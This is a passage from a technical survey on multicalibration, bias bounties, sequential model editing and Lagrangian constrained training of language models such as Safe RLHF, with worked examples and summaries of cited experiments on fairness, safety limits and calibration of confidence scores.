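*A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2023) describes the process as a game in which an adversary picks the worst slice and a learner adjusts the predictions. If the adversary found a large error in every round, the learner's total loss would exceed the limit guaranteed by its update rule, so a good predictor must appear within a limited number of rounds. For outcomes with k possible values, the paper reduces the number of searches from proportional to k to proportional to log k.

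### Corrections that disturb other groups

When groups overlap, correcting one group changes the predictions for some members of another. Suppose the groups to protect are "young" and "urban", and borrowers are split equally among young urban, young rural, older urban and older rural. Young rural borrowers repay 90% of the time and everyone else 50% of the time.

| | Young urban | Young rural | Older urban | Older rural | Average squared distance from the truth |
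|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Starting predictions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Add 0.2 for the young | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Subtract 0.2 for urban borrowers at 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Add 0.2 for the young at 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

At the start, the predictions for urban borrowers are perfect. Young borrowers repay 70% of the time on average, so the algorithm raises all of them to 0.7, which is too high for those who live in cities. Correcting the urban group then upsets the young one. A prediction of 0.7 had been right on average for the young, but the only young people who still receive it repay at 90%. The last correction deals with them. Twice a correction spoiled something that had been right, yet the last column fell every time. (Squared error equals this distance plus the randomness of the outcomes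 themselves, which no prediction can remove.)

The algorithm is guaranteed to reduce only the total error. When it stops, the predictions are calibrated for each group, but they may be less accurate for a particular group than they were at the start.

*The Statistical Scope of Multicalibration* (Noarov and Roth, 2023) extends the proof from averages to any elicitable property, under some technical conditions. A property of a distribution is elicitable if it is the prediction that minimises the expected value of some loss function. The mean is elicitable because it minimises expected squared error, and the median because it minimises expected absolute error. In the extended proof, each correction lowers the expected value of the property's own loss function instead of the squared error.

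They also cover some pairs of features, such as the mean and the variance, where the variance is not elicitable by itself. Their algorithm keeps a separate predictor for each feature and corrects them in turn. The slices used for one predictor depend on the current values of the other, so each round of corrections can upset the previous round. The process still ends because correcting the variance predictor never changes the mean predictor's values, so it can't undo progress on the mean. The mean therefore needs only a limited number of corrections over the whole run, and the variance needs only a limited number between any two of those.

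### Bias bounties

In *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022) open the search to outsiders, much as software companies pay people to report security bugs. A participant submits a group g and a model h that does better on g than the current model f. Requiring a better model rules out complaints about errors that nobody can fix. For instance, an image classifier will do badly on blurry photographs, and there may be no model that does better.

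Suppose the group makes up a share μ of the population and h lowers its average loss by Δ. The organiser accepts the submission if μΔ is at least some threshold ε, and from then on uses h for members of g and f for everyone else. The average loss over the population falls by μΔ, again because nothing changes outside the group. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the organiser can accept at most 1/ε submissions, or 100 at ε = 0.01, however many arrive. (The limit doubles when the organiser has to estimate the improvement from a sample.)

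A later submission can undo an earlier one's improvement where their groups overlap, so the system keeps old versions of the model. If an accepted group does noticeably worse under the new model than under an earlier version, the system adds a rule that applies the earlier version to that group. This repair has to pass the same test as a submission, so it also lowers the total loss and counts towards the same limit.

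The loss on every accepted group therefore stays within ε/μ of the lowest loss that any earlier version achieved on it, where μ is the group's share of the population. At ε = 0.01, that margin is 0.02 for a group with half the population, but 0.5 for a group with 2% of it, which gives the smaller group hardly any protection.

Groups that nobody has submitted have no protection. In an experiment on census data from Oregon, Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth added models for one demographic group after another. Native Americans and Pacific Islanders made up 552 of the 21,918 people. The error for this group rose considerably when the team added models for young and middle-aged people, before the group had its own model. The order of submissions also matters. On New York employment data, introducing the same groups in two different orders changed the final overall error rate by only 0.04 percentage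 points, but changed the rate for black residents by 6.5 points.

The team also tried the scheme in a class of 83 students. One of the most successful groups of students cut the error rate from 28.0% to 17.0% with its first two submissions, which were separate models for men and women. It needed another 13 submissions to reach 16.7%.

In that trial, each team worked on its own copy of the model. *Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger competition in which 139 students in about 45 teams improved one shared model of incomes in the southern United States. The teams made 6,914 submissions in a little more than a month, nearly half of them from one team that had automated the process. About 20 submissions, from 11 teams, were accepted into the shared model. Its final squared error on held-out data was 17,010.49, compared with 17,012.32 for the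 best model any team built alone. The difference is about 0.01%, which could easily be luck in a single competition.

The repairs were necessary. Some later accepted updates covered the whole population, and without repairs each would have raised the error on a group that an earlier submission had improved. Teams found it increasingly hard to make progress, and 13.6% of automated submissions passed, compared with 25.8% of manual ones. A bounty ends when participants stop finding improvements, so fixable errors may remain in groups that nobody thought to check.

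### Correcting a language model one behaviour at a time

A developer could try the same routine on a language model by repeatedly finding the behavioural property that most exceeds its limit and fine-tuning the model until that property is within the limit. But the proof that the routine ends requires each correction to leave the outputs for all other inputs unchanged, and requires every correction to lower the same quantity. Fine-tuning shared weights ensures neither. It also changes outputs for other prompts, and the developer judges one update by a harm score and the next by a refusal score, so no single quantity has to fall with every update.

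In this invented example, the corrections never end. A developer allows at most 3% harmful answers to dangerous prompts and at most 3% refusals of harmless prompts. Training against harmful answers makes the model more cautious about everything, and training against refusals makes it less so. Lowering either rate by one percentage point therefore raises the other by one point.

| | Harmful answers | Needless refusals | Sum |
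|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 3% | 8% |
| After correcting harmful answers | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| After correcting needless refusals | 5% | 3% | 8% |

Each correction achieves its aim, but after both the model is back where it started. Smaller steps wouldn't help, because the two rates add up to 8% at every level of caution and the limits allow a total of only 6%. It may still be possible to meet both limits. A model that was better at telling dangerous prompts from harmless ones might have a rate of 2% for each, but neither correction trains that ability.

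The developer could force the process to end by discarding every update that doesn't lower the sum, but it would then end immediately, with harmful answers still at 5%. In multicalibration, by contrast, every violated constraint has a correction that lowers the squared error, so the process stops only when no violations remain.

Multicalibration involves no trade-off, in part because the true probabilities satisfy every requirement. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth give another reason: the algorithm can build new predictors instead of choosing from a fixed family. A language model being fine-tuned, however, has a fixed architecture.

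Real training may still converge without a guarantee. If removing one point from either rate added only 0.3 points to the other, the excess in the example would shrink from 2 points to 0.6, then 0.18, then 0.054, and the developer could soon stop. But small side effects add up across properties. With six properties at their limits, a correction that removes one point from one property and adds 0.3 to each of the other five creates 1.5 points of new excess, so the total excess grows.

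### Thousands of edits to the same weights

The best evidence on long sequences of corrections comes from research on editing facts, such as who is president of a country. Locate-then-edit methods change a fact by adjusting a weight matrix, which they treat as a table that maps a key (the subject) to a value (the answer). *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. After about 2,000 sequential edits with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, two well-known methods, edits stopped taking effect and the model's general language ability fell sharply. The model still worked after 10,000 edits computed jointly, so the weights had room for all the edits, and the damage came from making them one after another.

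Joint editing minimises a single objective, the squared error on all the new facts plus the squared error on existing knowledge that should stay the same. A method that considers only the latest edit minimises a different objective each time. Liu and colleagues derived a sequential update that stores a summary of all earlier keys in a matrix of fixed size. Apart from rounding errors, the weights after each edit are identical to the joint solution, so the sequential edits share a common objective.

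Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LyapLock*, used a running penalty instead. Under standard methods, damage to existing knowledge rose steadily, and after 10,000 edits the models had lost nearly all their ability on other tasks. LyapLock sets a limit on the damage and keeps a running total of how far the damage exceeds it. The higher the total, the more weight the next edit gives to preserving what the model already knows. After 10,000 edits, average edit success was 94.41%, compared with 82.52% for the best existing method, and performance on other tasks stayed stable. The guarantee covers the long-run average damage, so individual facts can still be lost.

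Other researchers try to keep edits from interfering with one another inside the weights. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) edits sparse circuits, which are small sets of internal features linked to a fact, and preserved scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests after 3,000 edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that general abilities depend on a few dominant directions in the weight matrices, which repeated edits gradually disrupt. Protecting those directions let the researchers continue to 20,000 edits.

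Edits can interfere by accumulating, as well as by opposing each other the way harmful answers and refusals do. In *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, damage accumulated because later edits kept changing the same small set of coordinates, mostly in the same direction.

All of these experiments concern facts, and behaviours are probably harder to correct this way. An edit about a president applies to few prompts and has a known right answer. Harmlessness matters for a wide range of prompts, each with many acceptable replies, so the edit is harder to confine and a joint objective is harder to write down.

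### Corrections outside the weights

A developer can recover the guarantee by keeping the model's weights fixed and applying corrections outside the model. The bias bounty scheme then needs little change. The group g becomes a test applied to the prompt, and h becomes another policy, such as a fine-tuned copy of the model or the same model with a different system prompt. The loss becomes a judge's score for the response, between 0 and 1. If a prompt passes the test, h answers it; otherwise, the existing policy does. Replies to all other prompts stay the same, so the same proof applies, with the same limit of 1/ε accepted corrections. Liu and colleagues list several methods for editing facts that already work this way, keeping the original weights and storing the edits in an external memory, an added module or text inserted into the prompt.

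In the invented example, the developer would keep both versions of the model and send dangerous prompts to the cautious one and harmless prompts to the other. With a perfect test for dangerous prompts, both rates would be 3% and the process would end after one correction. Each mistake the test makes brings back some of the spillover. Siu and colleagues tried conditional steering, and it failed for bias because of such mistakes.

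The guarantee also requires a single loss, so the developer has to decide how many needless refusals are as bad as one harmful answer. A correction can then pass even if it makes one property worse. A stricter rule would accept a correction only if it lowers at least one property's average over all prompts by at least ε and raises none of the others. With k properties scored from 0 to 1, the sum of the averages starts at k or less and falls by at least ε with each correction. At most k/ε corrections can therefore pass, which is 500 for five properties at ε = 0.01. But the process may still reach the dead end from the example, where nobody can find an acceptable correction even though some limits are still violated.

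External corrections don't repair the underlying model. If someone words a dangerous request so that the test misses it, the uncorrected policy answers. The proof also assumes that the mix of prompts stays the same as when the developer measured the loss. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth acknowledge that bias bounties have the same weakness, because they can't correct errors caused by collecting the wrong data.

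## Can a game between a learner and an auditor train a language model under many constraints?

A game between a learner and an auditor can train a simple classifier under too many constraints to list, and the theory extends to any list of behavioural properties. However, the guarantee covers a random mixture of many models, while a developer usually ships a single set of weights. Researchers have adapted the method's main device, a penalty that rises and falls during training, to language models, but their best-known experiments each enforced only one constraint.

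In every round of the game, the learner retrains the whole model to account for the violations the auditor has found so far. Unlike multicalibration, the game therefore doesn't need corrections that leave the model's outputs on all other inputs unchanged.

### The two players' moves

Kearns and colleagues look for the lowest error compatible with rich-subgroup fairness. They allow the solution to be a mixture D, a probability distribution over classifiers. For each person, the system draws a classifier from D and uses its decision. The mixture's error is then the average of its classifiers' errors, and its acceptance rate or false positive rate in any group is an average too. Since a group's rate can be too high or too low, each group g gives two constraints:

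α(g) · (rate in g − overall rate) − γ ≤ 0

α(g) · (overall rate − rate in g) − γ ≤ 0

Number all these constraints and write vⱼ(D) for the left-hand side of constraint j. The Lagrangian adds them to the error:

L(D, λ) = err(D) + Σⱼ λⱼ · vⱼ(D), with every λⱼ ≥ 0

The Lagrange multiplier λⱼ is a penalty weight on constraint j. The learner chooses D to make L small, and the auditor chooses the weights, which can total at most C, to make L large. If D violates a constraint, the auditor can raise L above the error by putting weight on that constraint. If D satisfies every constraint, the auditor's best choice is to set all the weights to zero, and L equals the error.

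For fixed weights, the learner faces an ordinary classification problem in which some mistakes carry larger penalties than others. Suppose the auditor has put weight λ on a group whose false positive rate is too high, and the group contains a share q of the people whose true outcome is 0. The penalty for a missed positive is still 1. The penalty for a false positive is 1 + λ(1 − q) inside the group and 1 − λq outside it. Many standard training methods can approximately minimise the total penalty.

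L is linear in the weights, so the auditor's best move is to put all of C on the constraint that D violates most, or to use no weight if D violates none. The auditor therefore only needs to find the worst group and doesn't have to keep a weight for every group in G. Finding that group can be computationally hard, but the proofs assume that both players always solve their problems.

### Why the average of play is close to the best fair mixture

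The game runs for T rounds. In each round, the learner plays a classifier and the auditor replies with its best weights. D̄ is the mixture that picks one of the T classifiers at random, and OPT is the error of the best fair mixture.

1. The learner's regret r is how much more it paid per round than the best fixed classifier would have paid against the same weights. The best fair mixture would have paid at most OPT, because it violates nothing and its penalties are never positive. So the learner paid at most OPT + r on average.
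2. The auditor chose the best weights in every round, so this average is at least L(D̄, λ) for any fixed weights λ.
3. Therefore L(D̄, λ) ≤ OPT + r for all weights within the cap.

Setting every weight to zero gives err(D̄) ≤ OPT + r. Because errors lie between 0 and 1, putting all of C on the worst constraint shows that D̄ violates it by at most (1 + r)/C. With r = 0.01 and C = 100, the mixture's error is within one percentage point of the best possible, and no group exceeds γ by more than about 0.01. The number of constraints does not appear in these bounds. But the second step works only for an average over rounds, so the argument gives no guarantee for the last round's classifier.

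The learner's average regret has to shrink as the game goes on. In one version of the algorithm, the learner responds to the sum of all the auditor's past weights plus random noise, which makes its average regret fall in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds. To come within ν of the solution with probability 1 − δ on n examples, this version needs 4√n · ln(2/δ)/ν⁴ rounds. This bound is polynomial, but it comes to about 6.6 million rounds for 1,994 examples with ν = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and the learner has to train many classifiers in each round.

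In the faster version, called fictitious play, each player responds to the average of the other's past moves. Each round takes one training run per player and involves no randomness. Fictitious play is guaranteed to converge only in the limit, with no polynomial bound on the number of rounds. Kearns and colleagues used it in their experiments.

### Two rounds at a bank

In this invented example, half of a bank's applicants own their homes and half rent. 80% of the owners and 20% of the renters would repay a loan. The bank has four possible classifiers: approve only owners, everyone, nobody, or only renters. It wants equal approval rates with γ = 0.05, and the auditor's cap is C = 10.

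Round 1 has no penalties, so the learner approves only owners, with an error of 0.2. Owners are half the applicants, and their approval rate is 50 percentage points above the overall rate. Multiplying the two gives 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25, which exceeds the limit of 0.05 by 0.20. The auditor puts a weight of 10 on "owners approved too often".

In round 2 the learner compares these costs:

| Classifier | Error | Excess over the limit | Error + 10 × excess |
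|---|---|---|---|
| Approve only owners | 0.2 | 0.20 | 2.2 |
| Approve everyone | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Approve nobody | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Approve only renters | 0.8 | −0.30 | −2.2 |

The learner switches to approving only renters, because the Lagrangian rewards staying below the limit. The auditor then examines the half-and-half mixture of the two rounds. Under this mixture, every applicant has a 50% chance of approval, so the auditor finds no violation and sets its weights to zero.

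This mixture has an error of 0.5. Further rounds bring the error down towards 0.44, which the bank can reach by using the classifier that approves only owners with probability 0.6 and the one that approves only renters with probability 0.4. No constant penalty leads the learner to that second mixture. Below a weight of 1.2 it always approves only owners, above 1.2 it always approves only renters, and at exactly 1.2 the learner's objective is the same for all four classifiers.

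Both classifiers in the 60/40 mixture are as unfair as a classifier can be in this example, but the mixture is fair. If the bank insists on a single fair classifier, it has to approve everyone or nobody, and its error rises from 0.44 to 0.5.

### Experiments with classifiers

Kearns and colleagues first tested fictitious play on Communities and Crime, a data set of 1,994 US communities. The task is to predict which communities are in the top 30% for violent crime, so always predicting low crime gives an error of about 0.30. They treated 18 attributes as protected, mostly the racial make-up of the residents and the police, and the groups were all those a linear threshold on these attributes can define. Both players used linear regression in place of the perfect solvers assumed in the proofs. Most runs settled after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds. Unfairness was measured as the largest α · β found.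 The resulting trade-offs ranged from an error of 0.12 with an unfairness of 0.025 to an error of 0.21 with no unfairness.

In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) extended the test to four data sets of 396 to 2,053 records. On Communities and Crime, they cut unfairness from 0.026 to less than 0.005, while the error rose from 0.12 to 0.16. For a group whose low-crime communities make up 10% of the data, this reduces a 26-point gap in false positive rates to less than 5 points. On data about students' course results, they removed all the unfairness they could detect, while the error rose by two points. A rival method that constrained only one attribute at a time left much more subgroup unfairness on three of the data sets but did almost as well on the fourth, which concerns law students.

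The game did not always converge. On census income data, the error was still oscillating after about 180,000 rounds, probably because regression is an imperfect solver. The game still produced useful trade-offs because the team could pick the best mixtures from the whole run.

An imperfect auditor could also miss violations and make a classifier look fairer than it is. To check for this, the team ran Communities and Crime with just two protected attributes, the percentages of white and black residents, and measured all 400 groups on a grid. At first, mainly white communities had the higher false positive rate. By round 7 mainly black communities did, and by round 13 the bias had flipped back, much as in the bank example. By round 1,301 the largest unfairness in any of the 400 groups had fallen from 0.028 to below 0.0028.

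These results show that the game can work on real data with too many groups to list. But the models were linear, the data sets were small, and the team measured fairness on the training data.

### Any list of objectives

The proof does not depend on the constraints being about groups. Haghtalab and colleagues state the problem for an arbitrary list of objectives, each of which scores a model between 0 and 1 on each example, with lower scores being better. The aim is a model whose highest average score on any objective is within ε of the lowest that any model can achieve. A developer could make each of the 224 cells in Anthropic's test grid an objective.

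A long list of objectives slows the game only a little. An auditor can use Hedge, an algorithm that gives exponentially more weight to objectives with a worse record so far. With k objectives, its total regret after T rounds is at most 2√(T · ln k). Its average regret is therefore at most 0.05 after about 8,700 rounds for 224 objectives, or about 22,100 rounds for a million.

If both players have low regret, the mixture of all rounds is a good solution. If the learner has low regret and the auditor always gives its best reply, as in the multicalibration game, the learner's play in at least one round is good by itself, and testing every round's play on a fresh sample will find it. Mixtures may still be needed, however, because the learner's play in a single round can itself be a mixture, as it would have to be in the bank example.

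No known training procedure for large neural networks has a proven regret bound of this kind, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to language models. Even if it did, it would only be relative to the best achievable worst score, which may be unacceptable if the objectives conflict. Kearns and colleagues don't face that conflict because a classifier that gives everyone the same answer is always fair.

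### Safe RLHF and its single limit

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied the multiplier to preference training. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each response safe or unsafe. The team used these data to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, where a positive cost meant an unsafe response. They then trained the language model to maximise average reward subject to a limit on average cost. After each update, the algorithm raised the multiplier if the average cost was over the limit and lowered it if the cost was under.

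Three rounds of this process on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, reduced the share of harmful responses on the team's test prompts from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to human labels. Human evaluators also preferred the final model for helpfulness. The multiplier doesn't account for all of the improvement, since the team also collected new adversarial prompts before the second and third rounds.

Dai and colleagues also compared the multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100, and none of the fixed weights did as well. Weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed safety. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value should lead to the same policy if training finds the optimum. The multiplier's main advantage is therefore probably that it finds a suitable weight without a search.

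The cost model covers 14 categories of harm, but the method has only one score and one limit because a response counts as safe only if it is safe in all 14. A single limit can hide a failure in one category. If test prompts were spread evenly over the categories, an overall rate of 2.45% unsafe responses could mean a rate of 34% in one category and zero in the others.

### From a mixture to one set of weights

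Dai and colleagues kept the final model, but the game's guarantee applies to the mixture of models from all rounds. Storing the whole mixture is easy for linear classifiers, because thousands of them fit in a few megabytes. But 8,000 copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, would need 112 terabytes of storage.

A developer may not need to serve all the saved models. Given their average scores, a linear program can find a best mixture that uses at most one more model than the number of limits the mixture only just meets. With five such limits, six models would be enough. Serving six models is still awkward, and the developer has to train and save the candidates first.

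Averaging the models' weights is no substitute, because a neural network's output isn't linear in its weights. A network with the averaged weights may not produce the average of the models' outputs.

Another option is to train one model to imitate the mixture. A mixture of policies is itself a policy, in which the probability of each response is the average of its probabilities under the member policies. Suppose the imitation's probability for any set of responses differs from the mixture's by at most δ, averaged over prompts. Then the average of any score between 0 and 1 changes by at most δ, however many scores there are. But in a group that makes up a share μ of the prompts, the change can reach δ/μ. An imitation with δ = 0.01 therefore has no guarantee for a group with 1% of the prompts, which is a serious weakness if those prompts are the dangerous ones.

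### Replacing the multiplier with a fixed penalty

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* drops the multiplier, partly because averaging the parameters of a large model isn't possible. Its alternative is to maximise

average reward − λ · max(average cost − limit, 0)

with a fixed weight λ. The model pays for exceeding the limit but gains nothing by going below it. In the bank example, a penalty of this kind on any gap above γ, with a weight of 10, would make the learner approve everyone or nobody instead of swinging over to renters. It would find the best single fair classifier, with an error of 0.5, but it couldn't reach the mixture's 0.44.

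The guarantee is easy to derive. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and M, and let λ be the penalty weight. A policy that exceeds the limit by more than M/λ loses more in penalties than it could gain in reward over a policy that obeys the limit, so it can't be optimal. When M = 1, guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.01 requires λ = 100. But the guarantee doesn't cover the model the team trained, because it applies only to the exact optimum, which training a neural network may not reach, and because the team chose a moderate weight by experiment.

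In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, the new model had a win rate against the Safe RLHF model of about 59% for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, counting ties as half. The team had also replaced the cost model, so the improvement may not come from the penalty. On XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless requests with alarming words, human reviewers scored Safe RLHF's responses 0.89 and the new cost model scored them 0.91, but Safe RLHF's own cost model scored them 0.07. Training a model under a cost limit also teaches it to conform to the cost model's mistakes.

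### Making the last model converge

The penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point π₀ gives preference training one advantage over the bank example. For an idealised policy that can take any form, the exponential formula for preference training gives the best response to a multiplier λ on a harm score s, with R − λ · s in place of the reward R. As λ rises, this policy shifts gradually, whereas the bank's learner jumped from one extreme to the other at 1.2. At the right value of λ, this single policy is the best one that meets the limit, so no mixture is needed.

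The remaining difficulty is reaching that value. A multiplier responds to accumulated violations, so it may still be high after the violation has gone. The model then becomes overcautious, the multiplier falls too far, and the cycle repeats. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which one player raises the product x · y by changing x and the other lowers it by changing y. With a step size of 0.1, ordinary updates multiply the players' distance from the solution, x = y = 0, by about 1.005 each time, so after 1,000 steps they are about 145 times as far away as when they started.

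The team's optimistic method extrapolates from the latest trend. Their implementation updates the multiplier using twice the current violation minus the previous one. If the violation has fallen from 0.10 to 0.06, the update uses 0.02 instead of 0.06, so the multiplier levels off earlier. They tried a version of the method on a toy problem with one prompt and two responses, where the policy could give the more helpful response at most 30% of the time. Ordinary updates kept oscillating, while the optimistic ones converged.

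For the idealised policy, Li and colleagues prove that the distance to the best policy and the best multipliers shrinks at a geometric rate. This is called last-iterate convergence because it concerns the final model instead of an average. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that some policy meets every limit with room to spare, and that the starting policy gives every possible response at least some fixed positive probability.

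For a neural network, the guarantee is weaker. The final model only comes within some distance of the best one, and this distance depends on the error in each update and on the smallest probability the policy gives to any response. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible 100-token responses, so the smallest probability is at most 10⁻⁴⁵⁰, and the distance the theorem allows may be large in practice. The theorem also assumes that each update is close to a particular kind of gradient step, while the experiment used PPO, a common training algorithm that Li and colleagues regard as an approximation to that step.

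In that experiment, Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B with a single cost limit. The optimistic method met the limit with competitive rewards, while the ordinary method ended up less safe. But the researchers deliberately chose large step sizes that make ordinary updates unstable, so the comparison doesn't show that ordinary updates fail with more careful settings. They evaluated the models with a reward model and a cost model, without human judges.

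### Finding the multiplier without training the model

In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) avoid both the mixture and the oscillation by leaving the language model's weights unchanged. Under the formula for the idealised policy, average harm never rises as λ rises. They can therefore sample responses to a small set of prompts, estimate average harm for different values of λ, and find the right λ by binary search. When a user sends a prompt, the system generates several responses and returns the one with the highest value of R − λ · s.

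They tested this on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B with one cost limit. Multipliers smaller than the calibrated one broke the limit, and larger ones met it but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. A model trained with Safe RLHF still had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness.

The choice of judge affected the results. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, changing λ made hardly any difference. Its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models, so both ratings seem to have measured overall quality. A multiplier can trade one property against another only if the judges can distinguish them.

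### How many constraints researchers have enforced

Each of these four methods was tested on language models with one limit. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends Safe RLHF to models that handle images, also used one limit, as did an experiment in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that ran on a single consumer graphics card. By contrast, the fairness experiments enforced limits on every group in a class too large to list, although all those limits concerned the same statistic.

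Li and colleagues' theorem covers any number of limits, but the step sizes they suggest shrink with the square root of that number, so 224 limits would need steps about 15 times smaller than one limit does. The calibration method would also extend to multiple limits. Finding k multipliers for k limits is still a convex problem, though binary search on a single number would no longer be enough. Both methods require that some policy can meet all the limits at once.

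## What has been achieved by applying these methods to language model outputs?

Multigroup methods have made estimates of a language model's reliability much more accurate, and they can tune several output filters so that each stays within a set limit. A direct test on a model's word choice produced small and mixed changes. All of this work corrects something computed from the model's output (a confidence score, next-word probabilities, or a filter's threshold) and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

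### Confidence scores

A language model's false answers can be as fluent as its true ones. A confidence score estimates the probability that an answer is correct, and an application can use it to decide when to add a warning or withhold the answer. Multicalibration suits this problem well, with the question and the model's answer together as the input x, and an outcome y that is 1 if the answer is correct.

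Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, started by computing a raw confidence score. They showed a model the answer, asked whether it was true or false, and divided the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". Questions don't come with a list of attributes, as loan applicants do, so the researchers formed groups in two ways. They converted each prompt into a vector that represents its meaning and clustered similar vectors. They also asked the model yes-or-no questions about the prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics or needs high-school knowledge, and used each question to define a group.

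The original multicalibration algorithm overfitted because some slices contain so few examples that their average error is mostly noise. The team's version corrects larger slices, such as all group members with a prediction below 0.3 instead of those at exactly 0.3. It rescales the predictions in a slice instead of shifting them all by the same amount. It also stops when the squared error on separate validation data no longer falls.

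The table gives the squared error on six question-answering datasets, averaged over four models with up to 13 billion parameters. "No groups" means histogram binning, an ordinary calibration method that replaces each prediction with the share of correct answers among all those with a similar prediction.

| Dataset | Raw score | No groups | Original multicalibration | Improved multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
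| BigBench | 0.324 | 0.244 | 0.259 | 0.242 |
| MMLU | 0.305 | 0.230 | 0.252 | 0.225 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.261 | 0.236 | 0.252 | 0.236 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.476 | 0.204 | 0.305 | 0.202 |
| MathQA | 0.377 | 0.173 | 0.190 | 0.173 |
| TriviaQA | 0.280 | 0.203 | 0.208 | 0.197 |

The raw scores had a higher error than the 0.25 that results from predicting 1/2 for every answer. Correction reduced the error a lot, but little of the improvement came from using the groups. Histogram binning alone, which ignores the groups, achieved at least 93% of the improvement on every dataset and beat the original multicalibration algorithm on all six. On MathQA, the corrected scores did no better than a predictor that gives every answer the same probability.

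Groups might still matter for particular topics. On MMLU's law questions, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was about 36 percentage points (an average squared gap of 0.126). Histogram binning reduced the typical gap to 22 points, and the improved multicalibration reduced it to 9. But another method without groups, which rescales all the scores using two parameters, reduced it to 10. Multicalibration beat this rescaling on all 16 topics, mostly by small margins.

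### When ordinary calibration is enough

Hansen, Devic and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024). They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on tabular, image and language data, with models ranging from decision trees to language models of 90 million parameters. On the tabular datasets, the algorithms didn't improve the worst group's calibration for simple neural networks, because ordinary training had already made them nearly multicalibrated. Standard calibration methods sometimes did almost as well as multicalibration, with a small fraction of the computation and mostly without any settings to tune. Multicalibration algorithms were very sensitive to their settings and often needed many trial runs.

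Ordinary training can be enough, probably because correcting a slice lowers the squared error. A flexible network trained to minimise that error will tend to make such corrections by itself if it can represent them.

Hansen and colleagues found that the extra step can help when a model is poorly calibrated initially, and can also help large image and language models. Some language models may not need it. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* cites Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters and found their probabilities generally well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. A developer should therefore measure the calibration error on the groups that matter before trying to correct it.

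### Groups based on how a model reasoned

Additional groups are useful when they contain information that the score and the existing groups lack. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors* looks for this information in the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. For example, after calibration by topic, computer-security questions with a confidence of 70–80% had an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. These averages were close only because two errors cancelled out. The model was right 50% of the time when it had seriously considered more than one answer, and 90.6% of the time on the other questions.

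The researchers tested Qwen3-8B and defined ten groups with yes-or-no questions about its reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, corrects an earlier claim or checks a step independently. A second model, Gemma 4 31B, answered these questions from the reasoning alone. The researchers then ran the standard correction algorithm with topic groups, reasoning groups or both. The table gives the squared error on new questions. The second row follows from Qwen3-8B's accuracy a on each benchmark, since predicting a for every answer gives an error of a(1 − a).

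| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Same probability for every answer | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
| Calibration without groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, calibration without groups barely beat predicting a constant, so the raw score contained very little information about which answers were right. Nearly all the useful information came from the groups. Adding reasoning groups to topic groups lowered the error by 4.5% to 15%. The gain depends partly on which model reads the reasoning. With the much smaller Qwen3-4B, it was smaller on three of the four benchmarks, although the error still fell on all four.

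Large errors can remain on individual topics. On PopQA, which asks about obscure facts, calibration without groups left a typical gap of 66 percentage points between confidence and accuracy on the worst topic. Using topic groups reduced the gap to 30 points, and using both kinds of group reduced it to 31. Multicalibration by definition allows larger errors in smaller groups. Small topics also have few test questions, so some of the remaining gap may be noise.

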